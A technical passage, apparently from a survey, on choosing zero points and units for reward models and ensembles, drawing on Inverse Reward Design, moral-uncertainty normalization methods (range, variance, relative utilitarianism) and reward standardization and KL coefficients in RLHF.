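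Cutting off rewards at zero has a similar effect. *RLPR* (2025) rewards a model's reasoning by the probability that the model then gives to the known correct answer. It subtracts the probability the model gives that answer without any reasoning, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. On a question where the model starts at 0.6, reasoning that lowers the probability to 0.5 and reasoning that lowers it to 0.1 both earn 0. The paper reports that the adjustment made training more stable.

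Centering on demonstrations subtracts a single constant from each model's scores, so taking the minimum of an ensemble can still be unsafe. Suppose two reward models both average zero over all demonstrations, but on one prompt the first scores the demonstration at 2 and the second at −2. The minimum is then the second model's score for every response, unless the models' scores for a response relative to the demonstration differ by more than 4 points. Subtracting a running mean, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists among the standard remedies for reward model problems, has the same limitation. A developer could instead subtract each model's score for the demonstration on the same prompt, but that requires a demonstration for every prompt.

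### Centering a whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalize the average score of a whole training batch. They call this batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization:

penalty = λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

Because this penalty uses the batch average, scores on different prompts can cancel out. If a batch contains one pair scored at 6 and 4 and another scored at −4 and −6, the average is zero and so is the penalty, although the pair sums are 10 and −10. Other batches mix the prompts differently, so these offsets are still penalized to some extent. Averaged over random batches, the penalty is λ times the squared overall mean, plus λ times the variance of the pairs' midpoints divided by the number of pairs in a batch. With 100 pairs per batch, differences between prompts carry a hundredth of the weight of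 the overall mean, so the penalty does little to help an ensemble that takes the minimum.

Hong and colleagues aimed instead to prevent overoptimization. A reward model computes its score by multiplying a hidden state, the network's internal representation of the text, by the weights of a final layer. In their experiments, the size of those weights stayed near 1, so the growing gaps between scores came from the hidden states, which became larger and more varied in size. They blame this variation for inaccurate scores on unfamiliar text.

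Their explanation of why the penalty helps contains a mistake. They derive a gradient for each response that is proportional to the response's own score, which would push outliers hardest. But differentiating a squared average gives every response in the batch the same push, proportional to the batch average. Scores of 20 and −20 cancel in that average, so the penalty does nothing to restrain them. The hidden states did become less varied in the experiments, so the penalty has an effect that their argument doesn't explain.

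The experiments tested the method on reward models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using a larger set of synthetic preferences and an existing reward model as the gold standard. On new prompts, ordinary reward models' rank correlation with the gold standard fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses came from language models that did not appear in training. The batch penalty gave the best agreement with the gold standard on all four combinations of familiar and new prompts and responses. Dividing the rewards by their own size during training did worse than the ordinary loss throughout.

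On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences, the penalty raised one kind of accuracy and lowered another. The table shows the percentage of pairs that reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B ordered correctly.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
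| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The first row is a model that another team trained and published, so it may differ in other ways, but the other three rows show the same trend. Hong and colleagues consider the shift toward hard pairs an improvement because, in earlier work on RM-Bench, accuracy on hard pairs was the best predictor of a trained policy's performance and accuracy on easy pairs had almost no predictive value.

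They then trained a small Qwen2.5 policy against the reward model with λ = 0.001. Its answers had an average length of 1,337, down from 2,180 with the ordinary reward model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.41 to 9.02 percent. The 7 percent increase reported in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points. The shorter answers are the more convincing result. Since the zero of a single reward model does not affect the optimal policy, the improvement must come from changes in the gaps between scores, not from the centering itself.

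### Reference points for posterior samples

An ensemble of posterior samples also needs a zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward function with particular training situations in mind. The paper's robot treats that function as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it. The robot assumes that the written reward leads to good behavior in the training environment, and infers a distribution over the true reward.

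The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass, targets and lava. The designer's training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map is 5 percent lava. Because the training map has no lava, any reward for lava would have produced the same behavior on it. The posterior samples therefore assign lava different rewards, and a robot that plans for the worst sample should avoid it.

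In this setup, each sample is a list of weights, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features, which are numbers describing the state. Adding the same amounts to the features of every state adds a different constant to each sample's rewards. These constants correspond to the free constant C(x) in reward models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features of the training environment in this way leaves the posterior unchanged. The shift doesn't change which plan has the highest expected reward either, but it can change which plan has the best worst case. They write that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative", and that the planner must compare each reward with something.

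The problem appears with just two actions and two samples. Sample 1 scores action a1 at 3 and action a2 at 1, and sample 2 scores them at 2 and 3.5. The table shows what happens as each sample's zero moves.

| Zero of each sample | a1 in samples 1 and 2 | a2 in samples 1 and 2 | Mean picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3, 2 | 1, 3.5 | a1 | a1 |
| At a2 | 2, −1.5 | 0, 0 | a1 | a2 |
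| At a1 | 0, 0 | −2, 1.5 | a1 | a1 |
| Midway between a1 and a2 | 1, −0.75 | −1, 0.75 | a1 | a1 |

The mean score of a1 is 0.25 higher than that of a2 in every row. Ranking by the minimum puts a1 first on the raw scores, because its worst score is 2 and that of a2 is 1. When both samples are shifted so that a2 scores zero, a2 ranks first, because its worst score is 0 and that of a1 is −1.5.

The reference option scores zero in every sample, so its worst case is zero. The planner chooses another option only if that option scores above zero in every sample. Drawing more samples therefore makes the planner more cautious. If each sample has a 90 percent chance of scoring an option above the reference, ten samples all do so about 35 percent of the time, and fifty samples less than 1 percent of the time.

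### Three baselines and what they did in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract a baseline c from each sample's reward before they take the worst case. They tried three.

Using the initial state as the baseline sets its reward to zero in every sample. When the rewards for everything else differ widely between samples, the robot tries to stay in the initial state.

The training feature counts are the average features the robot would encounter if it followed the designer's reward on the training map. Setting their reward to zero in every sample makes the robot fall back on the mix of terrain the designer had in mind, which in Lavaland is dirt and grass in familiar proportions.

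The third baseline is the log normalizing constant:

c = log(sum over all trajectories of exp(reward))

Subtracting the log normalizing constant turns each reward into the log probability of that trajectory for an agent that chooses trajectories in proportion to exp(reward). This corrects for the total reward available under each sample. In the two-action example, the constants are 3.13 and 3.70, and the worst scores become −1.70 for a1 and −2.13 for a2, so a planner that maximizes the worst score picks a1. No option serves as the reference, so the planner has no fixed option to fall back on. When rewards are large, the constant is close to the reward of the sample's best trajectory, so the adjusted score is close to the negative of regret, the shortfall from the best option.

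Computing this constant exactly means summing over every possible trajectory. A similar constant, β log Z, appears when a developer trains an image generator with a KL penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) avoids computing it by subtracting a weighted average over several images made from the same prompt. The constant cancels because it is the same for all of those images. This is enough for the method because it only has to match differences in reward, but with the same centering, a worst-case planner would be using the average image as its reference.

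The planner can take the worst case over a whole trajectory, using the sample that gives the lowest total, or at each step, adding up the lowest scores. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar patches, which sample 1 scores at −4 and 3 and sample 2 scores at 3 and −4. The whole path scores −1 in both samples, but taking the worst case at each step gives −8 because it combines scores from different samples.

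Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared these options before running their main experiments. The largest difference was between taking the minimum at each step and taking it over a whole trajectory, and the per-step minimum was considerably more robust. They suspect this is because they represented the posterior with a limited number of samples. To avoid lava at each step, the robot needs only one sample that scores lava badly, whereas for a whole trajectory a single sample has to capture the worst case for every type of terrain at once. The per-step minimum may therefore have done well because it compensated for a rough posterior, and its advantage could shrink with more or better samples.

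The training feature counts did best among the baselines. The test maps resembled the training map apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a path with a familiar mix of terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. Their main experiments measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, a measure that doesn't penalize excessive caution. They acknowledge that the planner would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

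### Caution and accidents of encoding

Falling back on the reference is sensible when there is good reason to think the reference is safe. Stopping when it's unclear what lies ahead is safe for a robot on a lawn but not for a car on a motorway, even if both planners follow the same rule with the same baseline. The training feature counts are easier to justify as a reference because they describe behavior the designer accepted, but only if similar behavior is possible in the new environment.

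The minimum of several reward models works in the same way. If a developer subtracts each model's score for the human-written answer to a prompt, that answer scores zero in every model and beats any alternative that even one model scores lower. With Eisenstein and colleagues' pair penalty, zero lies in the middle of a typical pair, and usually no response scores zero in every model. The minimum then favors responses that no model scores far below the middle, which is a milder form of caution.

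If nobody chooses a reference point, the feature encoding sets one by default. Suppose a programmer describes terrain with three indicators, for dirt, grass and target, and encodes lava as zero on all three. Every posterior sample then gives lava a reward of exactly 0, whatever its weights. A worst-case planner without a baseline would therefore prefer crossing lava to crossing any grass that at least one sample scores below zero.

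## Equal say: range, variance and other units in moral philosophy

Philosophers who want to add up choice-worthiness across moral theories have argued mostly about units, because which option has the highest total depends on the theories' units but not on their zero points. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, compares six ways to set these units. Each method uses a statistic that measures how much a theory's choice-worthiness varies across options, and rescales the theories so that this statistic is the same for all of them.

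| Method | Quantity that every theory ends up sharing |
|---|---|
| Range | Best option minus worst |
| Max-mean | Best option minus average |
| Mean-min | Average minus worst option |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median option |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two options drawn at random |

Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Within a decision, it treats all theories' best options as equally right, and likewise their worst options. The next two methods began as objections. Amartya Sen had pointed out in 1970, discussing the same rule applied to people, that it would be just as symmetrical to set everyone's worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities sum to 1. This is mean-min normalization when everyone faces the same number of options. Andrew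 Sepielli asked why Lockhart equalized the maximum and minimum instead of the maximum and the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added the last three methods. None of the six rescales a theory that ranks every option equally, because that would mean dividing by zero and such a theory cannot affect the choice.

### Why equal influence

Sen and Sepielli took the number of candidate units as a sign that any choice among them is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer with the principle of equal say, that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They show that a natural-looking unit can easily violate this principle. Suppose someone compares average and total utilitarianism by assuming that they agree about worlds containing one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then vastly larger on the total view than on the average view, so the total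 view determines nearly every decision, even for a person who thinks it much less likely to be true. If the two theories are instead assumed to agree about worlds of 10^100 people, the average view determines nearly every decision.

A theory can also dominate a person's decisions when she gives it very little credence. Suppose someone is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If she assumes that both theories put the same value on a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people, because a millionth of 10^100 is far more than billions.

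One objection to equal say is that people owe fairness to other people, not to theories, so if little is at stake on a theory, the numbers should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond by separating three purposes a normalization might serve. It might describe how theories really compare, deliberately replace the true comparison to stop high-stakes theories from dominating decisions, or supply a common scale where no true comparison exists. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to the first purpose, but they think it clearly matters for the other two.

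For reward models, equal say is a reasonable starting point for a compromise between helpfulness and safety if nobody knows how a point of one compares with a point of the other. It is a poor principle for combining five estimates of a single reward, because the more accurate models should count for more.

### Four shapes of theory

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues test the methods on theories of different shapes. On a top-heavy theory, most options are nearly as good as the best and a few are terrible. A bottom-heavy theory is the reverse. On a bipolar theory, options fall into two groups and differ little within each, as when violating rights is forbidden and everything else is permitted. On an outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good or extremely bad.

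An example with ten options shows how the methods differ. The top-heavy theory scores nine options at 1 and one at 0, and the bottom-heavy theory scores one at 1 and nine at 0. The bipolar theory scores five at 1 and five at 0, and the outlier theory scores one at 1, eight at 0.5 and one at 0. The table shows the gap between each theory's best and worst options after each method has rescaled the scores to set its own statistic to 1 (a variance of 1 also means a standard deviation of 1). These gaps can be compared only within a row.

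| Method | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 10 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-min | 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Median deviation | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Mean difference | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.6 |

Max-mean gives the top-heavy theory nine times the scale of its mirror image, and mean-min does the opposite. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods for this reason. They also argue that range normalization, though it treats the mirror images alike, gives bipolar theories too much influence compared with outlier theories because it ignores everything between the extremes.

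In their example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism on which value is limited to a range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. On the absolutist theory, lying crosses the whole range from best to worst, while on the utilitarian theory, saving a family of four covers about 4 parts in 20 billion of the range. After range normalization, the case against lying outweighs the case for it by about 50 million to one. It would still prevail if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001 percent.

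Variance normalization may not help Sophie as much as the example suggests, because squaring makes the variance sensitive to rare extremes. Suppose absolutism forbids half of all options. Lying is then two standard deviations worse than not lying, or 0.02 after multiplying by the 1 percent credence in absolutism. If one option in a trillion is at a utilitarian extreme, the utilitarian standard deviation is at least 10,000 lives, so saving four people is worth at most 0.0004 and Sophie still shouldn't lie. She may lie only if the extremes make up less than about 4 options in ten million billion. Median deviation is much less sensitive to the extremes, since one extreme option in a trillion adds only a hundredth of a life to it.

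Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their intuitions do not settle which of the last three methods is best. They rely instead on two mathematical arguments.

### Say as distance from indifference

A theory that ranks all options equally never affects a decision. Its choice-worthiness function is uniform, meaning that it gives every option the same number. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose to measure a theory's say by the distance from its choice-worthiness function to the nearest uniform function. With n options, a function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and the uniform functions form a diagonal line through that space.

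Under ordinary Euclidean distance, the squared distance from the scores u1, ..., un to the uniform function with value a is

(u1 − a)² + ... + (un − a)²

This is smallest when a is the mean, where it equals n times the variance. The distance is therefore the standard deviation times √n. For example, a function that scores two options at −4 and 1 has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so it lies 2.5 × √2 = 3.54 from the diagonal. The proof in the article omits the factor √n, which doesn't matter when every theory covers the same options. Giving every theory the same distance then means giving them all the same variance. If the means are also set to zero, the results are the z-scores used in statistics.

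Other definitions of distance lead to other methods. The l1 metric sums the absolute differences |u − a| instead of their squares. This sum is smallest when a is the median, where it equals n times the median deviation. The l-infinity metric uses only the largest difference. That difference is smallest when a is midway between the best and worst scores, where it equals half the range.

The argument therefore supports variance, median deviation or range, depending on the metric, and infinitely many other metrics lie between the three that lead to these measures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor the Euclidean metric because it treats all directions in the space alike, though they concede that it is not obviously correct. It is hard to see a moral reason for treating all directions alike, because the axes are options that somebody could choose and a direction halfway between two axes is not.

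### Say as voting power

The other argument uses voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when every way the others might vote is equally likely. Credences can be any size, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the effect of raising a person's credence in a theory by a tiny amount p.

Suppose the theory puts option A ahead of option B by a gap g. The extra credence p reverses the person's order only if B was previously ahead by less than about p × g. Someone who knows nothing about the earlier leads should treat small leads of every size as about equally likely, so the chance of a reversal is proportional to g. Averaging over pairs of options makes a theory's voting power proportional to its mean difference, so equal voting power requires mean difference normalization.

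But winning matters more in some decisions than others. Under utilitarianism, a decision about a pinprick matters much less than one about a million deaths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply the chance that extra credence changes the choice by the amount gained, which is again the gap g. A gap of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 1, because the extra credence is ten times as likely to change the choice and gains ten times as much when it does. The average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so equal say now requires variance normalization.

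The gain must be measured in some unit, but the argument is supposed to determine the units. The proof requires gains to be measured in the same unit used for making decisions, and only variance normalization meets this condition while giving every theory the same expected gain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this the more natural reading of voting power. They tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best of the six methods because it is the only one that both arguments support.

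### Ten responses

The methods can disagree about a single prompt. Suppose a helpfulness model H and a safety model S score ten responses. H scores response P at 10, response Q at 0 and the other eight at 5. S scores five of those eight at 1 and everything else at 0. H is then shaped like an outlier theory and S like a bipolar one. Only P, with scores of (10, 0), and the five responses with (5, 1) are worth considering, because P scores higher than the other four on H and the same on S.

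With equal weights, range normalization divides H's scores by 10 and leaves S's unchanged. A (5, 1) response totals 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and P totals 1. Variance normalization divides H's scores by their standard deviation, 2.24, and S's by theirs, 0.5. P then totals 4.47 and a (5, 1) response 4.24, so P ranks higher.

Moving from P to a (5, 1) response loses 5 points on H and gains 1 on S, so P wins whenever H's unit is less than five times S's. The table shows the ratio of H's unit to S's for each method, first for the ten responses and then after adding two more copies each of P and Q.

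| Method | Ratio of units, 10 responses | Winner | Ratio of units, 14 responses | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | (5, 1) | 10 | (5, 1) |
| Max-mean | 10 | (5, 1) | 7.8 | (5, 1) |
| Mean-min | 10 | (5, 1) | 14 | (5, 1) |
| Variance | 4.5 | P | 6.8 | (5, 1) |
| Median deviation | 2 | P | 6 | (5, 1) |
| Mean difference | 3.6 | P | 7.3 | (5, 1) |

The copies of the most and least helpful responses add no new options, but they reverse the result for variance. P, the most helpful response, now totals 3.06 and loses to a (5, 1) response, which totals 3.61. The copies put more responses at H's extremes, which raises H's standard deviation to 3.27 and so reduces H's influence, while S's standard deviation barely changes.

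### Counting options

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss the same difficulty in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In their example, one theory scores four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If the decision-maker notices that the last option can be carried out in two morally equivalent ways, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the theories need rescaling.

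They solve this by giving each option a size, using a measure that adds up to 1 over all options. Splitting an option then divides its share among the copies, so the variance stays the same. In the ten-response example, giving each of the three copies of P and of Q a third of the original's weight would make P win again. A measure also makes variance normalization possible for many theories that have no best or worst option. Total utilitarianism is one, since adding happy people can always make a world better. Range normalization can't be applied to such theories, but their variance can still be finite if extreme options are rare enough.

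Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend taking the measure from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before any evidence. If the measure came from her current beliefs about which options she will face, the units would change as she learned. She might then choose an option knowing that she will later wish she had chosen differently.

When a language model samples the responses, its own probabilities provide a measure. If three of fourteen samples are copies of P, that is evidence that P is common, and correcting for the copies would be a mistake. But using this measure makes the balance between helpfulness and safety depend on which responses the model tends to write.

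### The advantages of range

Armstrong (2018), in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, reports on earlier joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, and reaches a different verdict. He says that the search for a clearly superior method failed, and that the crudest method, range, has surprisingly good properties. His options are complete policies, which specify what an agent does in every situation. The table shows the three properties on which the methods differ. He did not include median deviation.

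| Property | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Variance | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a utility function keeps its unit | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying an option changes nothing | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Splitting a situation by an irrelevant fact changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

To illustrate the last property, suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely. One theory has stakes only in rain, and another only in dry weather, where the agent chooses between a good and a bad option. Now suppose that in dry weather the agent will notice whether a distant star looks red or blue, with equal probability. The agent can now plan to choose well under a red star and badly under a blue one, or the reverse. Such mixed plans have middling value, so if all plans count equally, the variance of the second theory halves and its weight rises by 41 percent.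 The range doesn't change, because the best and worst plans are still to choose well or badly every time. Armstrong considers this a serious problem for variance, because an agent would have to worry about every irrelevant detail it might observe.

Armstrong has reservations about range. He finds it odd that the worst possible outcome should affect a theory's weight, and suspects that this makes an agent easier to extort. He finds max-mean most appealing, since an agent's job is to move the world from what a random policy would achieve to the best it can get. In the comments, one reader objects that range gives overwhelming weight to theories on which nothing very bad can happen. Another points out that nobody can list every policy in practice, and that variance is probably the easiest of these statistics to estimate from samples. Ease of estimation matters for reward models too, because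 the best and worst scores in a sample tend to move further apart as the sample grows.

A year later, *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (Armstrong, 2019) replaced the random policy in max-mean with a "random dictator". The agent imagines picking one utility function at random, according to its credences, and following the best policy for that function. It then rescales each function by the difference between the expected utilities, under that function, of the function's best policy and this lottery. Adding copies of an option no longer affects the scaling, because it doesn't change which option is best under any function.

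This method has a different fault, which Armstrong calls double counting. A function with high credence is likely to be picked as dictator, so its gap is small and rescaling enlarges the function's values. The agent then multiplies those values by the same high credence. With two functions at credences of 60 and 40 percent and different favorites, the gain from moving to the first function's favorite counts for 2.25 times as much as the opposite gain, although the ratio of the credences is only 1.5. In the ten-response example with equal credences, the method produces a tie between P and a (5, 1) response.

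### Relative utilitarianism

Economists have a stronger, axiomatic case for range. It starts from a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, society's preferences do too, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and gives everyone the same weight.

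Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that only this rule satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's axioms. They mainly relaxed his axiom that the ranking of two options depends on those two alone, to allow information about how strongly people prefer one to the other. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives a reason to relax it. Suppose one person assigns three options utilities of 1, 0 and α, and another assigns 0, 1 and α. The third option is a good compromise if α is near 1 and a bad one if α is near 0, but Arrow's axiom requires the same social ranking in both cases.

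The weaker axiom requires only that redundant options not affect how society ranks the others. An option is redundant if everyone considers it equivalent to the same lottery over the remaining options. An exact copy is the simplest case, so the axiom covers Armstrong's condition about copies. No lottery is better than the best option in it or worse than the worst, so adding redundant options never widens anyone's range. Brandl's rationale is that society should trade off people's utilities in the same way whatever options produce them. His own theorem extends the result to people who also disagree about probabilities, in which case society averages their beliefs.

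In the ten-response example, the three responses scored (5, 0) are redundant because both models give them the same score as the expected score of a coin flip between P and Q. If a developer deletes them, H's standard deviation becomes 2.67 and S's becomes 0.45, and a (5, 1) response beats P by 4.08 to 3.74. So under variance normalization, P's win among the ten responses depended on three responses that nobody would choose.

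*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler derivation that shows where range and variance normalization differ. Besides respect for unanimity, it uses three axioms. Separability requires that the relative weight of two people depend only on their own preferences, which rules out giving someone extra weight because her preferences differ from everyone else's. Invariance requires that redundant options not affect the weights, which also rules out giving someone less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity requires that everyone count alike. Variance normalization with a uniform measure satisfies separability and anonymity, since each person's unit depends only on her own utilities and the same formula applies to everyone, but it fails invariance. Anyone who accepts the rest of the framework and still prefers variance therefore has to explain why redundant options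 should matter.

Börgers and Choo's derivation requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it excludes some combinations of preferences. They present their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, not as an argument for how anyone should. They found errors in an earlier derivation by Dhillon, working alone, and don't know whether the errors can be repaired.

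Karni and Weymark (2024) derive relative utilitarianism more directly in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They measure how good an option is for a person by the probability p that makes her indifferent between it and a lottery that gives her best option with probability p and her worst otherwise. They assume that society should be indifferent between two options if one person prefers the first by as much as another prefers the second on this measure, and everyone else is indifferent. But the measure already puts each person's preferences on a 0-to-1 scale, and Karni and Weymark call using that scale to compare people a normative judgment. It treats everyone as equally capable of wellbeing, even if they are not.

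Range normalization is also sensitive to options that nobody would choose. If a new response scores 0 on H and −3 on S, both models rank it last or tied for last. But adding it widens S's range from 1 to 4, and P now beats a (5, 1) response by 1 to 0.75. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, recall that Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason.

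Gonczarowski and Segev use the range over only the Pareto frontier, which consists of the options and lotteries where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Adding or removing dominated options therefore has no effect. They derive this unit from six axioms, including a version of independence from irrelevant alternatives that concerns the size of differences as well as their order. However, the rule is less decisive in small cases. In the ten-response example, the frontier runs from P to the (5, 1) responses, so H's range shrinks to 5 while S's stays at 1, and P and the (5, 1) responses get equal totals. With two models and only two undominated score pairs, the totals are always equal.

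### Broad and narrow normalization

So far, the example has involved a single prompt, but most agents make many decisions. Narrow normalization, which Lockhart proposed, computes each theory's unit separately for each decision, while broad normalization computes one unit for each theory across all decisions.

Suppose a person expects to decide equally often whether to tell a white lie and whether to break a promise in order to rescue someone. Under utilitarianism, lying is better by 1 point and the rescue by 100. Under a Kantian theory, honesty and keeping the promise are each better by 50. She has 60 percent credence in the Kantian theory and 40 percent in utilitarianism. Narrow range normalization sets every gap between options to 1, so she follows the Kantian theory both times. Broad range normalization divides the utilitarian gaps by their average, 50.5, and the Kantian ones by 50. The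 rescue is then worth 0.4 × 1.98 = 0.79 against 0.6 for the promise, so she chooses the rescue but still doesn't tell the white lie.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad normalization mainly because it allows a decision to have higher stakes on one theory than on another. They also show that narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. In their book with Krister Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord tentatively favor narrow normalization. The three argue that a decision-maker cannot know where an option ranks among all the options she might ever face, but can at least estimate where it ranks among those in front of her. They use variance normalization only for theories that cannot really be compared, because a narrow method cannot get the relative stakes wrong when there is no fact about them. MacAskill and colleagues admit that removing losing options can change the winner,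 as deleting the (5, 0) responses did.

Neither version avoids every problem with sequences of choices. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that variance normalization can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every theory a person has any credence in.

The word "broad" can also mean two things. One is a single variance over all conceivable options. The other, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use, is the expected variance within a decision, taken over the decisions a person might face. They choose it partly because an option's choice-worthiness may depend on what else is available. Their voting-power proof, however, assumes that each option's chance of appearing is independent of the others', which makes the spread over all pairs of options relevant. Responses to prompts violate this assumption, because two responses compete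 only if they answer the same prompt. Without the assumption, the same reasoning makes the gaps between options within a decision relevant instead.

For reward models, this means computing the variance of each model's scores within each prompt, averaging those variances over prompts, and using the square root of the average as the model's unit. Training leaves a constant free on each prompt, which doesn't affect the variance within that prompt but would inflate the variance of scores pooled across prompts.

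## Rescaling over all the data

Developers often set a reward model's zero and unit by standardizing its scores over a large set of prompts and responses:

standardized reward = (r − mean) / SD

A standardized score of 2 means the response scored two standard deviations (SDs) above average. The same mean and SD apply to every prompt, so this is a broad normalization. Developers can compute both once and freeze them, or update them during training as running statistics. This method is variance normalization, but developers usually use it to stabilize training rather than to give each reward model equal influence.

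### From Atari to current libraries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's choices between short video clips to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. They fitted three reward models, each on a random resample of the comparisons, normalized each model separately, and averaged the results. They scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They called the Atari scale arbitrary and wrote that they could have adjusted the learning rate and the entropy bonus (a reward for varied behavior) instead.

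Normalizing each member before averaging can change which clip the ensemble prefers. Suppose one model scores clip A 2 points above clip B and has an SD of 2, while another scores B 0.5 points above A and has an SD of 0.25. The raw average favors A by 0.75, but the standardized average favors B by 0.5. Whether standardizing helps depends on why the second model's scores are so close together. If the model learned little from its sample of comparisons, standardizing gives more weight to unreliable scores, but if it happened to get stronger regularization, standardizing corrects an accidental difference in scale. Christiano and colleagues tested the ensemble against a single model, but they also changed how they chose the comparisons, and they did not test the normalization.

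In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) standardized rewards to keep their scale consistent when the reward model was retrained. They trained GPT-2 to summarize articles and to continue stories in a given style. In some runs they kept collecting comparisons and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random output layer. They normalized its rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the reference policy. Otherwise the same KL coefficient could have had a different effect after each retraining.

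This rescaling is now routine. *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on an open-source training library, lists reward normalization among its tricks for stabilizing PPO. It also normalizes advantages, which measure how much better a sampled response did than the average it is compared with and are used to update the policy. *REINFORCE++* (2025) standardizes advantages over the whole batch, the set of responses used for one round of updates.

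Some methods divide by something other than the SD. *HAEPO* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) standardizes returns in long tasks but divides them by their sum in one-step tasks. Dividing by the sum is risky for learned rewards because the result depends on where the reward model's zero lies. For example, rewards of 1 and 3 become 0.25 and 0.75. If the zero were 3 points higher, the same responses would score −2 and 0, and dividing by the sum would reverse their order by giving 1 and 0.

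### One reward and the KL coefficient

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant k doesn't change which policies are optimal when reward is all that counts, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes. With a KL penalty, it does change the optimum, but only in one way:

k × r − β × log(policy/reference) = k × [r − (β/k) × log(policy/reference)]

The factor k outside the brackets multiplies the value of every policy equally, so the best policy is the same as for the original reward with a KL coefficient of β/k. Rescaling a single reward therefore changes how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but not which responses it moves toward. If a reward model has an SD of 2.5, standardizing its scores and using a β of 0.05 is the same as keeping the raw scores and using a β of 0.125.

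The outer factor still affects the size of each update. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that advantages on too large a scale can make gradients explode, while too small a scale slows learning. The paper therefore divides by the SD of the batch.

With running statistics, the equivalent β changes during training. As the policy settles on a narrower set of responses, the SD of its rewards may fall, say from 2.5 to 0.5. A nominal β of 0.05 is then equivalent to 0.025 on the raw scores, down from 0.125. The KL penalty becomes five times weaker, possibly just when the policy is running out of real improvements and starting to exploit the reward model's errors. *REINFORCE++* avoids this by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward and then standardizing the difference, which keeps their relative weight unchanged.

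Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted β during training in some experiments, because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. They raised β when the policy's KL divergence from the reference was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This also compensates for a change in the reward's scale, but slowly, since β moved by at most 2 percent per update and took at least 35 updates to double. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most modern implementations keep β fixed, which leaves the drift uncorrected.

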